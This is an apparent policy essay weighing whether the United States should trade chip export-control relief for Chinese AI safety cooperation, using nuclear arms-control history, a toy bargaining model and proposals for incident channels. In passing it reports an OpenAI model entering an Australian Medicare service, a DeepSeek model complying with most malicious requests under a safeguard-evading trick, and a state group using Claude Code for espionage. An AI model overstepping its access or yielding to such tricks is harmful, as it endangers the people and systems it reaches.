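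His argument about timing is more developed. He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up in the 1970s, but that China should negotiate now because being behind makes it vulnerable. An earlier precedent is discouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that one analysis concluded the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Beijing could see a cap on AI in much the same way if it accepted one while behind.

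Non-proliferation has less of this problem. By Ferguson's own chronology, the Soviet Union was still behind when it signed the test ban in 1963 and the NPT in 1968, and neither treaty stopped it from catching up.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

**Private companies build AI.** Governments developed the first atomic bombs, and the scientists worked in what the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, calls "monastic, state-imposed isolation". Trump and Xi would have to impose any AI agreement on companies that profit from releasing models, and American companies can lobby and sue. Private development makes an agreement harder to carry out, but it also makes progress easier to follow because companies advertise what their models can do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, write that companies have joined restrictive arrangements before, to charge higher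 prices or keep access to valuable markets.

**AI has more civilian uses than nuclear technology.** Almost any business can use AI, whereas nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025). Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors who looked closely enough to distinguish them would also learn commercial and military secrets. This is a strong objection to limits on how China uses AI or how powerful its models become. It matters less for Mallaby's plan, which mainly restricts the release of dangerous models. AI's civilian uses might also help his plan, because a promise to supply AI could attract more countries than the NPT's promise of nuclear technology did.

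**AI models are easy to copy.** A country that builds one bomb still has to find the material for the next, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them and share them worldwide. The NPT survived India's 1974 test because other countries did not get the bomb as a result. A single open release of a dangerous model could make an AI agreement fail. This makes cooperation between the leading developers' governments more valuable, but leaves almost no room for failure.

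**Chips may be AI's only equivalent of uranium.** Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They doubt that chips qualify, because smugglers move them, China can learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number needed. Hatz adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Still, China's chip shortage shows that controls can hold back even a large, determined country for several years. Chip controls are better at limiting who can train a new leading model than who can run an old one.

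Chips also divide the United States and China because China wants chips that the United States controls. Uranium did not divide the superpowers in this way when they negotiated the NPT, since both could make their own bombs. In arguing against the trade, McGuire says he sees no Cold War precedent for helping China build advanced AI, because Washington and Moscow never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

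**The leader is only months ahead.** The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best AI models at two to three months, which is shorter than most estimates. A short lead gives the United States a reason to cooperate, because it cannot keep a capability from spreading for long on its own. But a short lead also encourages China to keep racing. McGuire thinks Beijing will not accept real constraints while it believes it can catch up.

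Much depends on whether a lead of a few months could produce a permanent advantage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both countries could gain from warning each other about large training runs if neither expects its lead to last. A leader that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to warn the other side. The two governments may also disagree about who is ahead, since air sampling can detect a nuclear test but not a better AI model. Some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the Soviets had tested their first bomb in 1949, even after American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles from the test on paper filters.

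**No catastrophe has shown the danger of AI.** Everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. Several of the works in Hatz's review note that AI has produced no comparable consensus about its risks, which makes it harder to win public support for strict rules. But this difference matters less than it first appears to, because the Baruch Plan still failed the year after Hiroshima, and banks have hurried to fix software flaws that Mythos exposed.

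**Six years is a long time in AI.** McGuire says models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, they would double 18 times in six years, a 260,000-fold increase. Nobody knows what that would mean in practice, but a treaty that took as long as the NPT would probably govern models that no longer mattered. The NPT has never needed to update its definition of a weapon because a 1945 bomb is still dangerous, but an AI agreement would need to update its tests regularly.

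The 1963 test ban is a better guide to how quickly talks can move. Negotiators needed only ten days in Moscow because they had already argued about the subject for five years and had dropped the hardest part. For AI talks to move quickly later, officials need to do much of the technical work before leaders are ready to sign.

### The common interest in excluding others

Mallaby's best reply to these differences is that the superpowers' shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries did not depend on uranium being scarce or radioactive. Coe and Vaynman explained the NPT by that interest, and Vaynman and Volpe later applied similar reasoning to AI. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, but its purpose would be to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, not to keep models from terrorists.

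McGuire also accepts the common interest and thinks the two countries will eventually have to cooperate on it. He disagrees with Mallaby about whether Beijing worries more about terrorists with AI than about falling further behind.

The shared interest in non-proliferation may not depend on the technology, but the means of acting on it do. In the 1960s the third parties were mostly governments. Washington could put pressure on West Germany because it relied on American protection, and Moscow had similar power over its own allies. A criminal group doesn't rely on either country for protection and needs only to download a model. The United States and China would have to stop the model at its source by restricting companies in their own countries. Under the NPT, the superpowers kept their bombs and most of their freedom, so an AI version would restrict its two sponsors more than the original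 did.

The US and China could also enforce an AI non-proliferation agreement selectively, as the superpowers did with the NPT. Beijing might lose interest in enforcing it if most of the criminals using Chinese models attacked Western targets, or one government might want an ally to have a model that the other considered dangerous.

### What a single case can establish

The Cold War shows that bitter rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology, but it is a single case, so it can't tell us how likely they are to do so again. Hatz finds the nuclear comparison useful even where the technologies differ, since negotiators can learn from a failure such as the Baruch Plan to avoid terms that lock in one country's lead. Daley likewise borrows methods from arms control, such as ways to weigh the benefits of inspection against the secrets it exposes, without assuming that the AI race has the same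 strategic logic.

The methods behind the NPT's past success may no longer work, even for nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and that the NPT's review conference that year ended without consensus. It says the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work now that there are three major nuclear powers. It describes agreements on the use of AI with nuclear weapons as promising, since the United States and China have already made modest progress there.

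The nuclear comparison is weakest as evidence that relaxing chip controls would secure China's cooperation. The superpowers agreed on the NPT without offering each other technology in return, so their success shows only that a government may cooperate without such an offer when it and its rival already fear the same third parties.

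## Would offering chip relief make an agreement more likely?

Under Mallaby's plan, China would have to restrict its own companies, a bigger sacrifice than the Soviet Union made when it signed the NPT. Beijing might therefore want something in return, even if it fears the same terrorists and criminals as Washington. Mallaby would offer relief from the chip controls. Others would tighten the controls or leave them out of the talks, and some expect that relief would gain very little from China.

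### The case for a trade, and three alternatives

Mallaby thinks the controls damage every other conversation with China. They cover chips, chipmaking machines and even advice from people with American connections, and he told The Wire China that the Chinese could hardly see them as anything but "an act of aggression". He isn't sure that Beijing would agree to a deal, but he doubts that Khrushchev was any more reliable than Beijing and thinks it would be a mistake not to try. Mallaby also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would like a safety deal best but would want the West to stay ahead if there is none, a view closer to that of Mallaby's critics.

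McGuire would tighten the controls, because he believes Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. In the article he wrote before the Beijing summit, he proposes "maximum pressure" instead. Washington would close the loopholes that let China buy, rent and smuggle American chips or make its own with American equipment. It would still talk to Beijing about safety but refuse to discuss chips. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, but doesn't show how he got that figure. He thinks that if China were that far behind, it might see American AI as a grave threat and welcome a deal that put even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to keep its word, he thinks, for fear that the Americans would use their better models to catch it cheating and retaliate.

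Anthropic made a similar case in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. It describes two scenarios for the next two years. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling and Chinese use of distillation and foreign data centres, and tightens the controls on chipmaking tools. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China does not match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves these gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones.

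Anthropic gives two reasons why a large lead would help safety. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would also give Washington leverage over Beijing. The memo also cites evidence that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When a US government centre tested a DeepSeek model using a common trick for getting round safeguards, it complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

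These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a bigger American lead would make Chinese labs more careful. A lab that fell further behind might cut more corners to catch up. A bigger lead also wouldn't end the race among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since the rules it wants would hold back its Chinese competitors. Fudan University made that criticism of a different policy essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. But McGuire, who doesn't sell AI models, reaches much the same conclusion as Anthropic.

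A third group would keep chips out of the talks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He thinks the Geneva talks went badly because the two sides wanted to discuss different things. A narrower conversation is possible now, he argues, because China takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for these risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results were similar to his company's. If both governments already want to manage these risks, neither has to offer the other concessions to discuss them.

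MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the negotiations, although they favour loosening them. MacCarthy (2026) calls the controls "a policy of the past" in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*. Someone can therefore want chip-control relief and still oppose trading it for AI safety cooperation.

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues on principle for keeping chip controls separate from a cooperation agreement. American law allows export controls only for genuine national security or foreign policy purposes, and the paper argues that historically they "were never treated as bargaining chips". The principle is reasonable, but the historical claim is inaccurate, because in 2000 the Clinton administration resumed satellite licensing in an explicit exchange for China's missile pledge.

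The last group doubts that the controls give Washington much leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting choke point because smugglers bring them in through third countries, developers are getting more out of each chip, and the benefits of AI depend increasingly on how widely a country uses it. It recommends several layers of control, including rules on who may use advanced models through the cloud and what they may ask, because "any single point of control will be circumvented". It does not discuss trading chip relief for AI safety, but if it is right, relief will be worth less to China each year.

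Anthropic disputes the argument about efficiency. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take chips, so a lab with more compute should discover more improvements. On this view, better methods make compute more valuable but cannot replace it. DeepSeek's success fits both accounts, since the company used its chips unusually well but says it needs more.

### Does tightening spoil the talks?

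Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks that Anthropic's approach would undermine the dialogue it is supposed to strengthen. In a passage quoted by Domino Theory, he wrote that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical safety talks "harder, not easier". However, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, he treats export controls as an important tool that officials need to keep refining.

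The events of November 2026 partly test this warning. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access on 16 November, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Even so, according to Bessent, the leaders agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

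Beijing then held back from retaliating. On 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, but that it "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington’s next chip move goes further".

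So one round of tightening did not end the talks, but Beijing had other reasons for patience, including the tariff relief in the truce and Xi's wish for calm before a party congress in 2027. Triolo's warning was also about technical talks on safety, where experts may tell each other very little even when their leaders are on friendly terms. There is no public record of how those talks went after the new rule.

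### A simple model of the bargain

A small model makes it easier to see where these writers disagree. Suppose that Washington offers chip relief and Beijing promises something in return, such as keeping dangerous models off the internet. The trade benefits the United States if

*p* × *V* > *L*

and it benefits China if

*R* > *C*

The table defines each letter and gives it an invented value. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the American and Chinese points are on separate scales.

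| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that China keeps its promise | 30 percent |
| *V* | Value to the United States of China's cooperation | 100 |
| *L* | Cost to the United States of the lead it loses | 40 |
| *R* | Value of the relief to China | 50 |
| *C* | Cost to China of keeping its promise | 30 |

*V* includes only cooperation that China would not have given without the relief. If Beijing would have kept a dangerous model off the internet anyway, Washington gains nothing by easing chip controls in exchange for that.

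#### All the relief at once

With these numbers, *p* × *V* is 30, less than the 40 points of lead the United States gives up. Washington should refuse unless it thinks the chance of compliance is above 40 percent.

China would gladly sign, since it would gain 50 points from the relief and lose only 30 by keeping its promise. But once it had all the relief, it would be 50 points ahead if it broke the promise and only 20 ahead if it kept it. Only the fear of punishment, or of losing later deals, would then give it a reason to comply.

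#### Relief in four instalments

Washington could instead deliver the same relief in four equal parts, one every six months, and stop if China breaks its promise. Each instalment would reduce the US lead by 10 points, so if China cheated from the start, Washington would lose only the first 10.

| | China complies (30 percent) | China cheats from the start (70 percent) | Average result for the United States |
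|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 − 40 = +60 | −40 | −10 |
| Four instalments | 100 − 40 = +60 | −10 | +11 |

Both rows assume the same promise, relief and chance of compliance, but instalments turn a bad deal into a good one. With instalments, Washington would break even if the chance of compliance were only about 14 percent.

Instalments should also make China more likely to comply. Each instalment is worth 12.5 points to China, and each six months of compliance subtracts 7.5. If China cheats right after the first instalment, it gets 12.5 points, compared with 20 if it complies throughout.

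If China complies until it receives the fourth and final instalment and then cheats, it gets 27.5 points. Washington, expecting this, would withhold that instalment. The third would then be the last, and China would have the same reason to cheat after receiving it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier instalment, so the whole bargain could fail before it starts. Washington can avoid this by offering a benefit with no final instalment, such as a yearly allowance for rented compute that continues as long as China complies.

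The American result also depends on how soon Washington notices a breach. If China cheated from the start and Washington delivered two instalments before finding out, the average American result would fall from +11 to +4. If it delivered three, the result would fall to −3. Instalments therefore suit a ban on publishing dangerous weights much better than a promise to protect weights from theft, because China could not break the ban in secret for long.

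Washington's reversals over the H20 give China reason to doubt American promises too. If Beijing saw only an even chance of getting relief worth 50 points, it would value the offer at 25, less than the 30 points it would lose by complying. Congress could add to the doubt. MacCarthy reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. If that became law, a president might promise relief he could not deliver, as Nixon did with Soviet trade. Granting the relief in instalments would help China, because it could stop complying as soon as the relief stopped.

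### Which numbers are in dispute?

Each position amounts to a claim about one or two of these terms.

| Position | Terms in dispute | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trade the controls | *L* and *V* | The controls add little to the American lead, and China's cooperation against terrorists is worth a great deal |
| Tighten them | *p* and *L* | China would probably cheat while it can still catch up, and the lead is very valuable |
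| Keep chips out of the talks | *V* | Shared fears can produce the useful cooperation without payment |
| Doubt the leverage | *R* | Relief is losing its value as China works around the controls |

Mallaby's view corresponds to a low *L*. If losing the lead subtracted 10 points instead of 40, the United States would come out ahead even if it gave all the relief at once. McGuire's doubts about Chinese compliance weaken the case for a trade. If the chance of compliance were only 10 percent, the average result for the United States would be −3 even with instalments.

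Singer's argument does not depend on whether China would cheat. If China would provide four-fifths of the cooperation without chip relief, *V* falls to 20, and even certain compliance could not make up for 40 points of lost lead. The best reply is that cooperation without relief has so far produced talks, while Mallaby wants a ban on dangerous open weights. Talking about tests requires very little of China, but a ban would hurt its companies, so Beijing is less likely to agree to one without relief.

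Triolo's warning concerns *C*. Chinese officials may suffer more politically at home for cooperating with a government that has just tightened the controls. But tightening also increases *R*, because it gives Washington more to offer later. The administration could, for example, offer to restore some of the rented compute that the November rule has just restricted. Beijing might reasonably resent having to make concessions to regain something it had a few weeks earlier.

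Estimates of *L* vary mainly because people expect different things from AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the critics' fears depend on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving soon. It doubted this because progress seemed to have levelled off, but models such as Mythos have since shown that it had not. The critics' fears still depend on how soon superintelligence arrives, though. If a lead of a few months could decide which country builds it first, *L* might be larger than anything China could offer. If AI instead spreads through the economy over many years, as Mallaby expects, a few months matter much less.

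### If the controls fail, why would China pay to end them?

Suppose that Chatham House is right that the controls are becoming less effective, and that *R* and *L* both fall by half. The United States would now benefit from giving all the relief at once, because it would gain 30 points and lose only 20. But China would refuse, because relief worth 25 points would not make up for the 30 it would lose by making the commitment. Weaker controls are easier for the United States to give up, but lifting them gives China less reason to agree. Mallaby says that the controls have failed, yet he expects their removal to help persuade Beijing.

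His best reply is that the controls can fail at their purpose and still hurt China. They were meant to keep China from getting powerful AI, and he thinks they have not done so. He grants that they slow China "a bit". Leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is holding them back. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of supplying the controlled chips "huge, really huge".

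Chinese complaints also suggest that China wants relief from the controls. In meetings described in a Townhall opinion column (2026), Communist Party advisers, lab directors and security strategists all complained first about export controls and then about limits on remote computing, and only after that asked to talk about managing risk. Some of this may be bargaining, since people who want a concession have a reason to stress how badly they need it. Chinese officials and state media have often said the opposite, that the controls are futile, and Anthropic suspects that these claims are also meant to influence Washington.

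For Mallaby's reply to work, relief has to help China much more than it harms the United States. Some uses of chips would do that, such as making a shopping app answer customers faster, which helps Alibaba without threatening the United States. But the same chips could run models for the Chinese army, and once they are in China, the United States would have trouble telling how they are being used. And if wide use of AI across the economy decides the AI race, as Mallaby expects, the chips that would help Chinese business most would also harm the United States most.

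Beijing has been turning chips away, which is a bigger difficulty. MacCarthy explains that Beijing sees reliance on American chips as a weakness that Washington could exploit at any time, and would rather accept a temporary performance gap than depend on them permanently. Mallaby's reply is convincing about Chinese companies but much less so about the Chinese government, which would have to sign the deal. Beijing would probably offer more in return for chipmaking tools, but those would be the hardest concession for Washington to take back.

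McGuire says compute is China's greatest constraint, which implies that an offer to ease it should be very tempting. He would probably accept that, because he objects to what would happen afterwards. Relief large enough to persuade Beijing might also let China catch up, and the United States would then have to trust China to keep its side of the agreement. In the Council on Foreign Relations episode, he said that neither he nor any state would be confident of that.

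### If a bigger lead helps, why would America accept limits?

McGuire expects a weaker China to sign an agreement because it would want limits on American AI. But a United States with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept those limits. Even when the US lead was a matter of months, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might endanger it. McGuire himself writes that China would have little leverage in such a negotiation.

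The strongest answer is that a lead over China does not protect the United States from criminals and terrorists. If Chinese labs trailed by two years instead of eight months but kept publishing their models, criminals would still get each dangerous ability, only later. Banks and hospitals would have more time to fix their software, but Washington would still want the releases to stop. It would give up little by agreeing to a shared ban on dangerous open weights, because the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. A company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals could also test its models for an extra three months and stay ahead.

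This answer works for non-proliferation but not for arms control, because the United States would have a good reason to restrict what gets released but hardly any reason to restrict how powerful its own models become. Yet McGuire expects the prospect of limits on American models to persuade China to negotiate. If Beijing wanted those limits and Washington offered only a ban on open weights, they might not reach a deal.

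It is also uncertain whether a bigger American lead makes China more willing to reach an agreement. The most suggestive evidence comes from what followed Mythos. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue the next month. According to Domino Theory, Bessent credited the American lead, telling CNBC that the discussions would have been different "if they were this far ahead of us".

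But McGuire also writes that Beijing had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, so its agreement to one in May changed little. The US lead has not yet led to any restriction on Chinese models. If China were falling behind, it might sign a deal, but it might also put even more money into Huawei or, as Ferguson fears, move against Taiwan's chip factories.

### Relief that Washington can stop

Mallaby would begin talks with the controls in force, but that leaves open who should act first after a deal. If the United States went first, China could take the chips and keep releasing models, while if China went first, its companies would lose foreign users while Washington could still back out. Alternating small steps would divide the risk, provided that Washington could stop the relief quickly and the chips China had already received did not matter too much.

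Chips meet the first condition poorly. McGuire told Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations episode that if the United States sold chips to China and later stopped, the effect would take a few years to appear. Attaching terms to the sale would not help much, because the United States would struggle to check and enforce them once the chips were in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns of this problem with the H200 licences.

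McGuire said an American cloud company could "press a button" and shut off a Chinese developer that rents its chips. Mallaby asked whether anyone would know which accounts to shut off, since a Chinese company could rent through a front, and McGuire admitted that this was complicated. An agreement could address this by giving relief only to named Chinese companies that prove who they are. The companies would have a reason to cooperate because they would otherwise lose the relief.

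The same delay affects maximum pressure. China would keep using the chips it already has, so a stricter ban on sales would widen the American lead only gradually. Restrictions on rented compute could have an effect much sooner.

Chips also lose value with age, which reduces the harm from a broken deal. If training runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, chips that can handle a leading run today could handle only about 6 percent of one two years from now. China would need new deliveries to keep up, so a threat to stop them would still matter even after a large first shipment.

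But this applies only to the race for the best model. A model that can help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous after better ones come out, and it gets easier to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that training methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, the same chips could in two years do nine times as much towards building a model with today's dangerous abilities. Chips that are soon too old to help China overtake America would therefore become more useful for building the kind of model that Mallaby wants to keep from terrorists. If China took the first instalment of chips and then broke its promise, those chips could improve the models it published.

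The value of chip relief to China will also change. McGuire expects the controls to hurt China more each year as training runs grow. He thinks by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to complete a leading training run in a reasonable time unless it gets a lot of American chips. If he is right, Washington could get more in return for relief by waiting. But relief will never be worth more to China than it is now if Chatham House is right. Waiting has a drawback in either case, because Chinese companies will keep publishing models in the meantime.

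## What obstructs the talks, and which smaller steps avoid the obstacles?

Washington and Beijing might fail to agree on what China should give in return for chip relief, but that is only one obstacle. Each suspects the other of using AI talks to gain an advantage, and their officials have often wanted to discuss different things. It is also unclear who in Washington could promise chip relief and deliver it. Several researchers have proposed smaller steps that avoid some of these obstacles, mostly by requiring less of both governments.

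### Suspicion on both sides

McGuire writes that Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for the stronger power to protect its lead. Some American arguments for AI talks would confirm this suspicion. According to Chow, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Without that visibility, she said, Americans would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read this might hesitate to tell an American about an accident at a Chinese lab.

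Some American critics think Beijing is eager for arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could exempt Chinese ones. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet cheating in the Cold War. They also argue that because China is behind, a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, without seeking its cooperation.

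McGuire and these two authors all want tighter controls, but they disagree about what Beijing wants. Both accounts could be partly right if Beijing likes rules it helps write but distrusts rules from Washington. That would fit both Cai Cuihong's insistence on reciprocity and China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. Like Vaynman and Volpe's objection, this counts against limits on how China uses AI, but not against a ban on publishing dangerous weights. According to a note in the paper, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic does campaign for tighter chip controls.

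They treat Chinese cheating as a certainty, which goes further than the record supports. China kept its 1997 promise to end nuclear aid to Iran, but repeatedly interpreted its promises about missiles loosely. A more recent case supports their distrust. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, and had broken into roughly four. An agreement about terrorists and criminals would not cover hackers who work for a government.

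Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, accepts that the distrust is real and blames both governments for it. Washington restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, and considered security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao worries that such moves could ruin the dialogue before it achieves anything.

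She would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where she thinks the two governments are most likely to cooperate early. They could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither accepts. They could also let scientists meet online or in third countries, without fear that taking part would make later travel harder.

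A negative list would be hard to enforce because investigators often can't prove who was behind a cyberattack. But it would give each government an agreed standard to cite when it complained, and neither would have to open its labs to the other.

### A standing forum

In Geneva in 2024, Washington sent officials who worked on technology, while Beijing put its department for North America in charge. The 2026 talks have had a different problem, because the officials in charge also negotiate tariffs. Bessent announced the proposal for AI incident warnings alongside Greer, who was there to announce the new Board of Trade (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). Officials who spend most of their time on soybeans and tariffs may know little about testing a model for biological dangers, and they have reasons to trade one subject against another.

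Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum with its own staff and a narrow subject. They work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The forum would have four jobs:

- agree on what the two governments mean by an AI risk or an AI incident
- routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
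- set up procedures for warning each other of an incident
- review incidents afterwards

A coordinating group would supervise subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. Existing defence channels would handle the physical risks of military AI, such as a collision caused by an autonomous ship. If both governments staffed the same subgroups, American engineers would be less likely to meet Chinese diplomats with no technical brief.

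#### The maritime talks

Godek and Elmgren base their forum partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid accidents. The agreement has lasted more than 25 years, but its record is mixed. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Officers from both sides met under the agreement that September to discuss how to avoid another collision. In August 2022 China cancelled the talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

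Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime record supports the claim that they can last, but it also suggests that a similar AI forum would be most useful for agreeing on procedures in calm periods and learning from accidents afterward, since Beijing might suspend it during a crisis.

#### The incident channel

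Emergency lines between the two countries have done worse than the maritime talks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of IAPS research by Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, recounts several failures. Nobody in Beijing answered American calls on the hotline after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the Hainan collision. A separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice of a call, and a runaway AI system attacking banks could do most of its damage in less time than that. China left that line unused during Pelosi's visit and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

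Elmgren and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, because they think military ones are more likely to stop talking when relations worsen. Its staff would exchange technical messages regularly to stay in practice for emergencies. Neither government would have a legal duty to use it. Messages would give facts about what a system was doing, without assigning blame.

For the American side, IAPS suggests the State Department, which already runs a centre for exchanging nuclear notifications. It would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests new models from the leading American labs. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The plan doesn't include the Treasury or the trade officials who negotiated the September agreement.

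IAPS also defines an incident, which the official texts do not. An incident occurs when an AI system malfunctions, falls under someone else's control, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, and this endangers life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. The June case in which an OpenAI model entered an Australian Medicare statistics service would probably not qualify, since it seems to have endangered nobody. This high threshold would prevent large numbers of trivial alerts, but governments would have to use the routine exchanges to learn from near misses.

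The channel would also exclude attacks by the other government. That is sensible, but in the first hours officials often don't know whether an accident, a criminal or a state caused the incident. They would have to report what they could see before they knew whether the channel covered it.

Elmgren and Koh feared that China might demand concessions for joining, as it had with earlier channels. They thought this less likely if China valued the warnings as much as Washington did, and they saw signs that it did. For example, China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Events in September support their view. Bessent kept chip controls out of his proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and Beijing agreed to set up a channel within a week.

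### Sharing safety without sharing capability

A forum on testing would raise another problem, because discussing a good test can help a rival. To test whether a model can help design a new pathogen, testers have to work out which steps are hardest and what a successful answer looks like. A developer could use the same knowledge to train a model to help design one.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) would judge each technique by how much it adds to safety and how much to capability. He would probably want even an adversary to have a hypothetical technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Many real techniques would be harder to judge. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and much more useful. When a technique seems too risky to share, Sheehan suggests discussing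 general approaches to testing.

#### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over whether to tell Moscow about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. The argument for sharing was that a stolen Soviet warhead, or one fired by a rogue officer, would endanger Americans too. But a good lock sits deep inside the warhead, so a detailed explanation could reveal how the weapon works. Better locks might also make a government more comfortable keeping its weapons ready to fire.

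One solution was to share the idea but keep the engineering secret. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech but left out technical details that would have helped a weapon designer. Three decades later, China asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads.

Sheehan's suggestion of discussing general approaches is close to what McNaughton did, but it may protect secrets less well in AI. A country that knew about the locks still had to design and build them, while a capable lab might reproduce a testing method from a fairly short description. Before a meeting, American officials would therefore have to decide what to withhold, with advice from people who build models.

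#### "AI safety in parallel"

MacCarthy and Schonander borrowed their idea of parallel action from Sheehan, who calls his wider approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would act for its own reasons, but would also exchange warnings and good practices with the other. He thinks each side can teach the other something, because Americans have studied the safety of the most advanced models for longer, while Chinese officials have spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing. Sheehan does not want the United States to copy that system, which also serves censorship, but thinks Americans could learn from how it works.

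The approach does not require trust. If Chinese officials said they took a danger "very seriously", the Americans could ask detailed questions, and the answers would often show whether the Chinese had thought hard about the problem. That would help Washington predict what China might do, although officials can understand a danger and still ignore it. The questions would also reveal something about American concerns, so both governments would have to accept giving away some information.

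Sheehan opposes exchanging chip relief for safety work, and would have the Americans walk away if that trade was all the Chinese wanted. He thinks a government that acts only to win a concession will do the work half-heartedly. This is persuasive for research and testing, which require people to look for problems that nobody has asked about. It is less persuasive for Mallaby's main request, that companies keep their model weights private, because a company can do that without caring why.

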